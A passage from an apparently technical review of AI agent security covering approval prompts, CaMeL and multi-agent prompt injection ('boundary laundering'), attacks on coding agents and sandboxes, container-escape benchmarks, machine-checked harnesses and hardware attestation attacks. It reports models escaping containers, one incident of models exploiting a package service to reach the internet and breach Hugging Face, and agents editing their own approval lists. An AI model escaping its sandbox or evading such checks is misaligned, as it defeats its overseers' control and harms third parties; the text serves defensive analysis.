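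*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the action would do. For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script, but not what the script does to the user's files. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often approval works.

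Frequent approval is also hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on software practitioners, warns that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code approve automatically more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped reading approval prompts and started watching the work instead, which can be sensible when they can undo the agent's mistakes.

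Designers can make systems ask users for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. CaMeL would suit this because its plan exists before any tool runs. However, the plan might say only that a message will go to the address in Acme's email, and the worker would approve it without knowing the address. Users could also write standing rules, though a rule that tells the agent to ask first still produces a prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) groups such rules by everyday consequences, like spending, sending and deleting, so that people without a software background can set them.

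### Would stronger models lose less?

Defenders of these designs reply that much of the performance penalty comes from weak planners and will shrink as models improve. The developers' own figures support this, since CaMeL trailed the undefended agent by 29 points with GPT-4o but by only 7 with a stronger model. Nikolaou and colleagues' results partly support it too. If a stronger planner had repaired all 22 failed plans and the policies had allowed them, CaMeL would have completed 71 of the 97 tasks, or 73%. Xu and colleagues found that, within Google's Gemma 4 family, the share of attempts without a runnable CaMeL program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models grew. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the penalty for a multi-agent version trends downward with more capable models.

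Other results suggest the opposite. Across all 15 of their models, Xu and colleagues found no significant link between a model's capability and how often its programs or policies failed. Their largest model had only 35 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the leading models. Chang and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss, because GPT-5.6-Luna completed all 40 original office tasks with no defence but only 27.5% of the rewritten ones with CaMeL. The rewriting may have made some tasks harder, but the 90% completion rate with PromptArmor suggests that this was not the main cause of the drop.

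A better planner also doesn't change what the policy forbids. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested an agent with similar information-flow rules on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that certain classes of task require softer defences. A planner that knows the rules, such as Kolluri and colleagues' Prudentia, can avoid some refusals, but not when the task itself needs a flow that the policy bans.

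To test the reply, someone could run successive models from one developer on the same tasks and policies, with and without CaMeL. The tasks would have to be harder than those in AgentDojo's office suite, where an undefended agent can already complete everything. The tester would need to record the cause of each failure: a program that did not run, a plan that did the wrong thing, a policy refusal, or a request that nobody could plan without first reading the data. They would also need to count approvals, because an agent can finish more tasks by asking for approval more often. If the reply is right, the first two causes should nearly disappear as models improve, and the gap between the defended and undefended agents should close with them. If refusals and unplannable requests make up most of the remaining gap, better models will not close it.

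## Does every action really pass a check?

Blocked tasks and approval prompts are justified only if an agent cannot act without passing the check. Bhattarai and Vu's command gate, He and Yu's broker and Kairos all depend on this condition. Documented failures show that it does not always hold. In some cases, no check took place. In others, the check relied on a false record of where some text came from, or it covered the agent but not another program acting on the agent's behalf.

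### Eleven attacks, by the assumption that broke

Christodorescu and colleagues name the security principles that each of their eleven attacks violated. They list secure information flow for all eleven, because in each attack an outsider's text directed the agent, private data went where it should not have, or both. The table lists the other principles beside the assumption that failed in each attack. Devin, Amp and Cursor are coding tools like Claude Code, and ChatGPT Operator controls a web browser.

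| Product and harm | Assumption that broke | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked emails | A message that someone sends the user cannot start a search of the user's data | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin put its files on the public internet | The agent will publish only what it is testing | Least privilege |
| Devin leaked secrets | The agent's everyday tools will not carry secrets out | Least privilege |
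| ChatGPT's Mac app kept leaking conversations | Only trusted text enters the app's long-term memory | Tamper resistance |
| Amp ran an attacker's commands | The agent cannot edit its own security settings | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek gave away a user's account | A browser only displays the model's answer | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools let an attacker control the user's terminal | A terminal only displays the model's answer | Complete mediation |
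| ChatGPT Operator leaked personal details | Data from a site where the user has logged in stays on that site | None |
| Cursor leaked keys and passwords | A ticket describes work but does not direct the agent | Least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance |
| Claude Code leaked keys | A command that needs no approval cannot send data out | Least privilege |
| An agent that operates a computer ran an attacker's commands | A web page cannot direct what the agent does in other programs | Least privilege, human weakness |

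The last attack's entry is unusual because the attack adapted a trick that criminals use on people. Least privilege failed in six cases, complete mediation in four and tamper resistance in three. Christodorescu and colleagues chose the attacks to show variety, so these counts do not measure how common each failure is.

The labels are also debatable. The paper's summary table marks fewer principles for Cursor than the description does, and it adds human weakness for Operator. Claude Code asked users to approve many commands that could send data to unknown computers, but it exempted one by mistake. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as a failure of least privilege, but it also breaks Anderson's rule that the system must always invoke the check. In Amp's case, the check kept working, but the agent could rewrite the list of commands that needed no approval. The broken assumption is therefore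 a better guide to the repair than the name of the principle.

Some fixes reintroduce a component that an attacker can fool. ChatGPT now checks which web addresses the app may contact. But Christodorescu and colleagues point out that software often needs a classifier to decide whether a web page is trustworthy, and classifiers make mistakes.

### One agent's data becomes another agent's instructions

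CaMeL protects an agent by letting only the user's request shape its plan. Many products now divide a job among several agents. An orchestrator receives the request and calls specialised agents as if they were tools, and each of them treats the orchestrator as its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a system is not secure even when every agent in it runs CaMeL.

One example system has an orchestrator, a database agent, and a notification agent that can send emails and Slack messages. The user asks the orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all the job applicants. One record in the database contains an instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside address.

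The database agent returns the records, but neither its planner nor the orchestrator's planner reads them. A quarantined model writes the summary, which the orchestrator's interpreter still treats as untrusted data. So far CaMeL has worked as designed, and both agents have followed the same plans as they would have without the hostile record.

The orchestrator then puts the summary into a sentence that asks the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treats the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planner follows the hostile instruction in the summary and plans an additional email to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it crosses to the next.

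CaMeL ran without any policies on tool calls, since choosing some would have been arbitrary. The mail policy in the earlier CaMeL example would not have helped. It allows a message if the address comes from a trusted source, and the notification agent would have found the outside address in text it mistook for its user's request.

The problem is general. Peters-Gill and colleagues define control-flow integrity as the property that an agent's tool calls follow a plan determined only by the user's request and other trusted information. Suppose a system has at least two agents arranged in a tree, and agent A has a tool that returns untrusted data. A must have a child it can call or a parent that can call it.

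- If A has a child, some request makes A use the tool and then give the child an instruction that contains the result. The child's plan then depends on untrusted data.
- If A has a parent, some request makes the parent call A, receive the result, and call A again with an instruction that contains it. A's second plan then depends on untrusted data.

Either way, the system lacks control-flow integrity even if each agent has it. The proof assumes that for any two tools an agent has, some request makes the agent pass the first tool's result to the second. That is a mild assumption for a useful agent. The proof shows that a dangerous request exists, but it doesn't show that ordinary requests are often dangerous.

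### A separate channel for data

Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each call to another agent in two. The orchestrator's plan would now contain this call:

```python
notification_agent(
    message="Send the summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary},
)
```

The notification agent's planner reads `message` but not the contents of `variables`. Its program fetches the summary at run time and passes it to the Slack tool. The interpreter rejects any call where `message` depends on a tool's output, so the orchestrator cannot mix the two channels by accident. The interpreter also keeps each value's tags when the value moves to another agent, so a policy about the applicants' data applies throughout the system.

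Every agent then plans from trusted text alone. Replacing each call to an agent with that agent's plan, all the way down the tree, produces a single plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. As in ordinary CaMeL, untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches the system takes.

To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo by dividing its tools among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator. Each figure below is the attack success rate over 949 attacks.

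| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for most of the 12.9%. The 0.2% is about nine successful attacks out of 4,745, all of which involved boundary laundering. Nine attacks are not much evidence for the separate channel, and the proof is a better reason to adopt it. The low figure for individual CaMeL may also understate the risk, because the benchmark takes its attack goals from a test for single agents. An attacker who knew how a company divided work among its agents could target the boundary between them.

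Running CaMeL in each agent blocks some attacks on groups of agents. In one published attack, public data causes a database agent to open a private database as well. With CaMeL in each agent, this attack failed in all five trials by Peters-Gill and colleagues. It should fail every time, because the data cannot add a step to the database agent's plan.

For a company that has already accepted CaMeL, the repair reduces task completion only slightly further. On AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator delegates professional tasks to four agents, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the separate channel lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, these drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

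Systems without CaMeL also lose track of where text came from. *When Context Gets Root* reports that all six coding harnesses it tested could relabel text from a tool as a message from the user. The agent and any automatic reviewer then treated that text as having the user's authority.

### Trusted programs that use the agent's files

A sandbox for a coding agent usually lets it write inside the project folder and protects the rest of the machine. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways around this protection in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity, found over several months at the security company Pillar. In almost every case, the agent could escape without breaking the sandbox, by writing something that a trusted program outside would later run or rely on.

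| Assumption that broke | Findings | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the project folder are only data | 4 | Cursor (3), Antigravity (1) |
| A command's name shows that it is harmless | 1 | Codex |
| A list of forbidden operations includes every dangerous one | 1 | Antigravity |
| Only the agent's own process can act for it | 1 | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI |

The largest group exists because a software project contains instructions for the programmer's tools as well as code. Some files specify how to build or test the project, and others name programs for the editor to start automatically. Editors follow these files because people used to write and review them. When an agent writes one, the sandbox checks the write and correctly allows it, but the editor then runs the named program outside the sandbox, where no check applies.

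Multics solved part of this problem in hardware. If code in ring 5 could write a segment, R1 was at least 5, so code in rings 0 to 4 could not execute that segment. A privileged program therefore could not run instructions that a less privileged one could write. It could still read the segment as data and act on what it found, as an editor does with a settings file. Biba's strict rule would prevent this by forbidding the editor to read the file, but then the programmer could not open the agent's work.

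The other three findings involve older mistakes. Codex let a Git command run without approval because the command's name suggests that it only reads, although its options can change what it does. Antigravity's sandbox on macOS allowed actions by default and blocked only known dangers, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults. In the last finding, the agent could contact Docker's background service, which has far more power over the machine than the agent.

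Cohen and colleagues recommend recording whether a user, a downloaded project or an agent created each file, and requiring approval before an agent changes anything the host will run automatically. They also want helper programs to run under the agent's own restrictions. This last measure goes furthest because nobody has to list the dangerous files in advance.

Pillar's summary lists the five findings outside Antigravity as fixed. Google downgraded the two in Antigravity as difficult to exploit. It said that exploiting one of them would require an attacker to trick the user or get them to trust a project containing hidden instructions. Programmers download other people's projects all the time, so that condition is not hard to meet. Pillar's findings show that these routes existed, but they don't establish how often hidden instructions would lead an agent to take them. Pillar also sells a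 product that monitors for this kind of failure.

### What an allowed service can reach

Docker's background service gave the agent the same access to the machine that the service had. Any service that a sandbox is allowed to contact can do the same, and that service may in turn have access to others.

Let a → b mean that component a can cause component b to act, either by sending it a request or by writing a file that b uses. A list of permitted addresses limits only the arrows that leave the sandbox. The agent's reach is the transitive closure of all the arrows, written →⁺, which is the smallest relation that satisfies two rules:

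- if a → b, then a →⁺ b;
- if a →⁺ b and b →⁺ c, then a →⁺ c.

The reach of a is then

Reach(a) = {b : a →⁺ b}.

Suppose that the mail assistant runs in a sandbox S. It may contact a package server P, from which it installs software, and a broker B that sends mail. It also saves its summaries in a shared folder, where an indexing program X reads them. X can open all the company's files, F. The package server downloads software from the internet, I. The broker hands messages to the mail server M, which delivers some of them over the internet. The arrows are

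S → P, S → B, S → X, P → I, B → M, X → F, M → I.

| Arrows followed from S | Components reached |
|---|---|
| One | P, B, X |
| Two | I (through P), M (through B), F (through X) |
| Three | I again (through B and M) |

The list of permitted addresses contains only P and B, but Reach(S) = {P, B, X, I, M, F}. The company could fill the package server in advance and disconnect it from the internet, which would remove the arrow P → I. The internet would still be reachable through the mail server.

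This calculation gives an upper limit, because it assumes that every service will do anything it can for whoever contacts it. A broker that writes only to Dana gives the assistant very little of the mail server's reach, and a package server that only fetches named packages is similarly limited. But these restrictions hold only while the service has no exploitable flaw, so each service on the path belongs to the trusted computing base. The company has to consider what an agent could do through a service after taking it over, as well as what the service is for.

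In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet but let them install software through an internal package service. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet, then broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

### Faults in the boundary

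A network filter can also give the wrong result for a connection that it does check. The cloud company Vercel rents out sandboxes that run in microVMs. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains that the company's filter runs on the host, where code in the sandbox cannot change it. When a program opens an encrypted connection, the filter compares the requested hostname and the destination address with the customer's rules. The filter normally forwards permitted traffic without decrypting it.

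In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reports that the security startup AIR found a way for data to leave despite this filter. A weakness in how servers handle digital certificates allowed a server on the customer's list to pass data to one that was not. The sandbox never contacted the second server, so the filter had nothing to block. The filter may therefore have been tamper-proof and checked every connection, but its rules covered only the connection from the sandbox to the first server. When AIR announced the flaw in October 2026, its co-founder said that Vercel did not yet know how to fix it. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

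Docker Sandboxes had a simpler fault. It limited web traffic to approved sites but, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), forwarded name lookups (the requests that translate a site's name into an address) for any name without checking the policy. A lookup carries a little information out of the sandbox, so this was a plain failure of complete mediation. The entry rates the flaw as medium severity.

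Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, a package for confining programs, did not properly enforce its network limits when a user listed no permitted sites, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025). A user who tried to block every site could therefore get one of the loosest policies. Anthropic has released a patch, but the fault shows why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to deny access by default.

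The software that sets up a container can also be flawed. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which many AI services use, had a flaw in the steps that prepare a container before it starts. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* rates its severity 9.0 out of 10. *NVIDIAScape*, by Wiz, which discovered the flaw, explains that a malicious container could take full control of the host. This broke the assumption that a container cannot influence the privileged software that creates it. Cloud providers often run several customers' containers on one machine, so a flaw of this kind can expose customers who did nothing wrong.

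### How well models escape from containers

These cases show that boundaries have faults, but not whether an agent could find and use one on its own. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures this with SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Each task puts the agent in a container with one planted weakness of a known kind. The agent knows it must escape, but not what the weakness is. It succeeds if it reads a particular file outside the container. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes is still confined.

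Four tasks involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the container software or its settings, and six involve the host's kernel. Each model made five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, GPT-5.2 in 27% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. Large models usually solved the easiest tasks, which mostly represent common configuration mistakes and would take a security professional less than half an hour. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle difficulty level. No model solved any task at the two hardest levels.

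GPT-5.2 scored low partly because it often asked for authorisation or declined to continue. It stopped trying in 92.3% of its failed attempts. That behaviour is welcome, but a company that relies on it is trusting the model rather than the container for protection.

Within two months, Marchand and colleagues had tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in each of the 18 tasks. This result is not directly comparable with the earlier percentages, because the token limit was 40 times higher and a task counted as a success if one of five attempts succeeded. Mythos failed 14 times, so if it made all 90 planned attempts, it succeeded in about 84% of them. In all 14 failures it had crashed its own sandbox, which would probably alert someone in a real system.

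The benchmark shows that a capable agent can find a known weakness in a container without help. Many of the original runs cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford many attempts. The success rate also rose steadily with the number of tokens, so a model that fails under one token limit may succeed under a higher one. The benchmark does not show that a well-maintained container would fail, because every container had a known weakness, nobody was monitoring, and escapes from the surrounding virtual machine were outside the scope.

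### Were these badly built sandboxes?

Defenders of isolation can reply that this evidence concerns badly built sandboxes. A careful engineer would not leave network limits off when the list of permitted sites is empty, or let an agent contact a powerful background service. Most of the flaws now have patches. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating a plain Docker container as insufficient, and cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use at least a virtual machine.

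The reply is right about several of these cases. The fault in sandbox-runtime, the unchecked lookups in Docker Sandboxes and the planted weaknesses in SandboxEscapeBench all have known remedies, and none of these flaws is evidence that isolation is a bad idea. A boundary that occasionally fails is also better than none, because an attacker must first find the fault.

But specialists at companies such as NVIDIA, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic built these systems. Even in SandboxEscapeBench, a test of sandboxes, models found four unintended ways out during development, which the researchers had to close. Two of them used default login details that the researchers had left in the virtual machine. If specialists make such mistakes, an ordinary company should expect to make them too.

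Vercel already used microVMs, so following the advice about containers would not have prevented its flaw. Vercel (2026) had also offered up to $1 million in total to researchers who could escape its sandbox in the two weeks from 18 August, about six weeks before AIR's announcement in October. The programme concentrated on isolation, and the largest reward was for reading or changing another customer's data, so a leak of a customer's own data might not have qualified. Either way, the bounty could not have shown that the sandbox was secure, because Anderson's objection to testing by attack applies.

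The reply is weakest where every part worked as designed. Each CaMeL agent protected its own plan. The sandbox kept the coding agent in the project folder, and the editor followed the project's settings. Vercel's filter allowed a connection to a permitted server. The harm came from how the parts combined, and stronger isolation of the agent would not have stopped the editor or the permitted server. Someone has to examine the whole system, including programs that nobody thinks of as part of the sandbox.

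A defender could test the reply by publishing a map meant to show every arrow in a system, then inviting outsiders to attack the system. If the successful attacks all exploited bugs in the listed components, better engineering would fix the problem, but if many of them used arrows missing from the map, the builders did not know what their sandbox had to contain.

### What machine-checked proofs cover

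Better engineering can include mathematical proof. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon written in Lean, a programming language that also lets a computer check proofs about the code. If a change to the code breaks a proved property, the new version does not build.

L3M is designed to limit what a model can do on the assumption that hostile text has completely taken it over. A person first grants the agent a set of rights. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each right, and every operation on files, processes or the network requires the matching token. The token also carries limits, such as which computers the agent may contact. These tokens are capabilities in Hardy's sense. A hostile email cannot create a token, even if it changes what the agent requests.

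An agent that creates another agent can pass on only rights that it holds. If the parent has the grant g and requests the rights r for its child, the child receives

g′ = g ⊓ r, so that g′ ≤ g,

where ⊓ keeps what g and r have in common. A parent that may contact only the mail server cannot create a child that may contact the whole internet. The same inequality applies at every level, so no descendant starts with more than the first agent's rights, leaving aside the branches where each agent stores its own work.

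| What the proof covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The text of a file path cannot lead outside the agent's folders | Links that redirect a path, which L3M checks at run time |
| A new agent never has more rights than its parent | Rights that a person grants later |
| An agent receives tokens only for rights in its grant | Forged tokens, which the build is designed to prevent but no proof excludes |
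| A program that the agent writes for itself uses only approved operations | Faults in the software that loads the program and carries out its operations |
| Under the default settings, a reviewer sees every call to a tool whose effects nobody can undo and no token limits | Whether the reviewer, which is usually a language model, judges the call correctly |
| L3M can restore a file to its contents before a recorded edit | Whether Git returns the contents it stored |

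Of these, the proof about the reviewer comes closest to complete mediation. But a web request or an upload to an approved server can go ahead without review, because a token has already limited its destination. L3M classes such actions as "tame" even though they cannot be undone.

Each theorem covers one check in the code. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks are safe in combination, but they have not proved this for a whole session. They also have to trust the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, six small C files, several ordinary programs such as Git, and the model's provider. The list is precise, but the Linux kernel alone is far larger than anything Anderson would have considered small enough to verify. A flaw in the kernel could let an action bypass the checks even if every proof is correct.

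L3M would limit the damage in the three-agent example but not prevent it. The hostile record could still reach the notification agent as an instruction, and if that agent was allowed to email outside addresses, it could send the applicants' details. Eisenach and colleagues leave it to whoever builds on L3M to keep untrusted text away from an agent with authority. Multi-CaMeL does this with a separate channel.

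L3M addresses some of Pillar's findings well. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file that tells the computer how to build a project, but L3M will not run it until a person has approved its exact contents. The approval applies to a hash of those contents, so any later edit cancels it. This protects the builds that L3M runs, but the check does not apply to an editor that opens the same folder outside L3M.

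The proofs help least with controlling information flow, which failed in all eleven of Christodorescu and colleagues' cases. An agent allowed to read a secret key can copy the key into a file and upload that file to an approved server, and every token check will pass. L3M reduces this risk in some places by separating the right to read private data from the right to send data out. For example, a container step that can read private source code has no network connection, and neither does any later step in the same plan. But whoever writes the grant can undo this by giving one agent both the private code and permission to contact any computer, and L3M will accept that grant.

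## Does hardware trust survive an attacker who holds the machine?

L3M's proofs assume that the computer runs L3M's code faithfully. A company that rents its computers relies on attestation for evidence of this, and attestation relies on secret keys inside the processor. In 2025, researchers with physical access to an Intel server copied one of these keys, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to stop such an attacker.

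### What the vendors promise

A threat model lists the attackers that a product should resist and those it need not. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) describe the threat model for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. It builds on the threat models for Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The attacker may control the host's operating system, hypervisor and start-up firmware, intercept traffic between the CPU and the GPU, try to replace the GPU's firmware, and unplug the GPU. The model excludes denial of service and elaborate physical attacks, such as opening the GPU's package to probe its memory, which would probably destroy the chip.

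The CPU makers exclude more physical attacks. A server's main memory sits in removable modules, and the memory bus, the wiring between them and the processor, is much easier to reach than the inside of a chip. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) puts physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel says its server memory encryption gives only limited secrecy against a physical attacker and no protection against one who alters data or puts old data back, a limit it says it published in 2021.

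Systems built on these processors have the same gap. It is especially serious for PAL\*M, because the vendor making a claim about its model may own the machine used to prove it, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude attacks that use devices on the memory bus or swapped GPUs.

### What a device on the memory bus can see

Three attacks published in 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

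| Attack | Intel server processors affected | What the interposer does | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 3rd-generation Xeon | Makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory | SGX memory, which the attacker can read and change |
| WireTap | 3rd-generation Xeon | Records encrypted data on its way to and from memory | SGX secrets, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 | The same, on newer DDR5 memory | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX |

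The list of processors comes from Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the device costs under 50 euros. The same team had shown a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but Battering RAM shows that the underlying hardware is still exposed.

Earlier work had put the price of recording memory traffic at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, did it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Their device could record only one of the server's memory channels, so the attacker needs control of the host's operating system as well as physical access, and the machine's owner has both.

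TEE.fail and WireTap work because the processor encrypts memory deterministically. Let K be the key, a an address and m the data. The processor stores

c = E_K(a, m).

Two writes to the same address produce equal ciphertexts exactly when the data is equal, so someone watching the bus learns when a value repeats. If a program only stores one of sixteen values at some address, only sixteen ciphertexts can appear there, and the watcher may work out which value each one represents.

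Intel's older SGX processors for personal computers didn't have this weakness. They used something closer to c = E_K(a, n, m), where n changes on every write, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertexts. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up so it could encrypt up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Intel has indicated that it can't repair the encryption engine in existing processors with an update.

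AMD's newest server processors, the Zen 5 generation, stop a malicious hypervisor from reading ciphertexts through software, but the ciphertexts still cross the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues used ciphertexts captured there to extract signing keys from a program inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. The program's code was constant-time, meaning that its running time doesn't depend on the secret. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest this standard defence against side channels, but it doesn't hide repeated values in memory.

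### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than one leaked secret

A customer who accepts a quote assumes that only genuine processors hold keys that lead to valid signatures, so a valid signature means that a genuine processor measured the software and obtained the hash in the quote. TEE.fail disproved that assumption. Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on a single Intel enclave, whose key certifies the keys that sign quotes. Chuang and colleagues copied that key from a machine whose status was "UpToDate", meaning fully trusted. They could then sign a quote containing any hash for any computer, even one with no protection running.

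If a thief steals the mail assistant's password, the company loses the contents of one mailbox and can change the password. A thief who steals an attestation key can set up an ordinary server that passes as a protected one. The server's quote passes the victims' checks, so the model's developer sends it the key that decrypts the weights, and the workers' computers send it their emails. The thief needs physical access to only one machine, which doesn't have to be the one the victims use. The vendor can revoke the key, but only once it knows about the theft.

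Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on BuilderNet, part of the system that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. A dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's confidential settings and trade ahead of its users without detection.

When many machines share a secret, an attacker can target the least protected one. In Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its contracts private, every participating machine holds the same master key inside an enclave. Chuang and colleagues obtained it by extracting a different key from one machine's enclave. They did not attack Intel's attestation, so better protection for the attestation key would not have stopped them.

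### The GPU's report depends on the CPU's

A confidential GPU signs its own report as a seemingly independent second check. Chuang and colleagues passed this check with a report from a GPU in a different computer. One of their test applications, a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

The attack did not break the GPU, and the GPU's report was true. But the report proves only that a genuine GPU in confidential mode exists somewhere. The customer also needs to know that the virtual machine is protected and that it sends its work to that GPU. Both depend on software inside the virtual machine, and the CPU's quote is the evidence for that software. Once someone can forge the quote, the GPU's report does not show where the emails go.

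Tying each GPU report to one particular computer would stop anyone from borrowing a report, but it wouldn't protect the memory of the virtual machine, which holds the emails and weights before encrypting them for the GPU. If that memory is unprotected, the owner can read them there, even when the GPU is genuine. Gu and colleagues also conclude that compromising the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection.

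### What outsiders could check in NVIDIA's design

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, studied how an H100 exchanges data with an SEV-SNP virtual machine. NVIDIA publishes the code of two of its drivers, so the researchers could add monitoring to them. They also intercepted calls to the closed components, searched NVIDIA's patents, and examined the shared memory that a hostile host could read. They identified six routes for data.

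| Route | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | The contents are encrypted, but the host can track the calls and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop them |
| Memory copied through that processor | The time taken may reveal the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory faults | A counter reveals when a fault occurs, which is a low risk |
| Memory that the CPU and GPU address jointly | Some command queues are unprotected, though signatures may stop altered commands |
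| Erasure of freed GPU memory | The host can watch the erasures and tamper with the signal that one has finished |
| CUDA, the software that runs programs on the GPU | Unknown |

These findings show that NVIDIA added encryption to older software piece by piece and left some of the coordinating signals unencrypted, but none of them exposed a user's data or a model's weights. Gu and colleagues reported the findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting those signals and making the timing less revealing.

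The last row is the most important because CUDA moves the model's weights and the user's data. Its main components are closed, so the researchers could only infer what it ought to encrypt. The GPU's control registers, which the host could use to inspect or reconfigure the GPU, were also hard to assess. The researchers read all 16 MB of the register space, four bytes at a time, and found that confidential mode cut the share of reads that returned a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02%. That leaves 1,042 readable locations, and NVIDIA doesn't document what most registers do. It is also unclear how the GPU's internal processors divide their work. NVIDIA attributes attestation to one processor in a talk and to another in its patents.

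Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyze completely, and nobody outside NVIDIA can judge whether the GPU's firmware meets that standard. The study also tested only one H100 with two driver versions, and did not cover Blackwell or multi-GPU systems.

### "Out of scope", and the guarded building

The vendors' reply has merit. They published the exclusion before the attacks, and a product that protects a guest from a compromised hypervisor is valuable even if it can't resist physical attacks. AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. Intel doesn't plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities and says TEE.fail does not change its position. For attacks like Battering RAM, Intel recommends an integrity mode available on its 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. This mode can detect altered memory, but it can't detect a device that only reads memory traffic.

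Many customers buy this hardware so that they don't have to trust the operator. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE separates who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. If the chip is secure only while the operator keeps attackers away from it, the operator is both running and securing it. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) complains that companies using TEEs make exaggerated promises, so some customers may never have learned that the protection excludes physical attacks.

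Operators can answer that their data centres have guards and locked doors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also says that machines there resist physical attacks better, since the attacker has to install a device. To rely on this protection, a customer needs evidence of where the machine is, because a valid attestation quote doesn't show whether the processor is in a guarded building. TEE Anchor proposes that an organisation endorse the machines it controls, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure customers that a confidential virtual machine runs in a data centre. Intel points out that owners can already use the platform certificates they hold to identify their machines.

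Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which users accept only particular CPUs that are known to be in secure places. Let G be the set of all genuine CPUs and L the listed ones. Without a list, a thief can buy any CPU in G and extract its key at leisure. With one, the thief needs a key from L, which is far harder to get. But one key from L may be enough. If each of 1,000 listed machines independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its key, the chance that at least one had lost it would be

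1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%.

The list also has to cover each processor's past, since someone could have copied its key before it reached the building.

Separation of privilege would help against TEE.fail. The attack needs both a device on the memory bus and control of the operating system, so an operator could make sure that no single employee has access to both. This rule would help C8s, the cluster design that trusts the staff who house the machines but not the system administrators, although two employees could still collude.

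None of this protects a customer from the operator, who already holds the machine. An inventory would only confirm that, and better locks would not keep the operator out.

### Three adversaries

How much all this matters to the company with the mail assistant depends on whom it wants to keep out.

| Adversary | What a TEE adds | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | A second barrier if the tenant takes over the hypervisor | Side channels through shared hardware |
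| Remote intruder who controls the host's operating system | Blocks direct reading of the guest's memory and undetected changes to it | Software flaws in the TEE, exposed signals, denial of service |
| The machine's owner | Blocks the same software routes | Devices on the memory bus and forged attestation |

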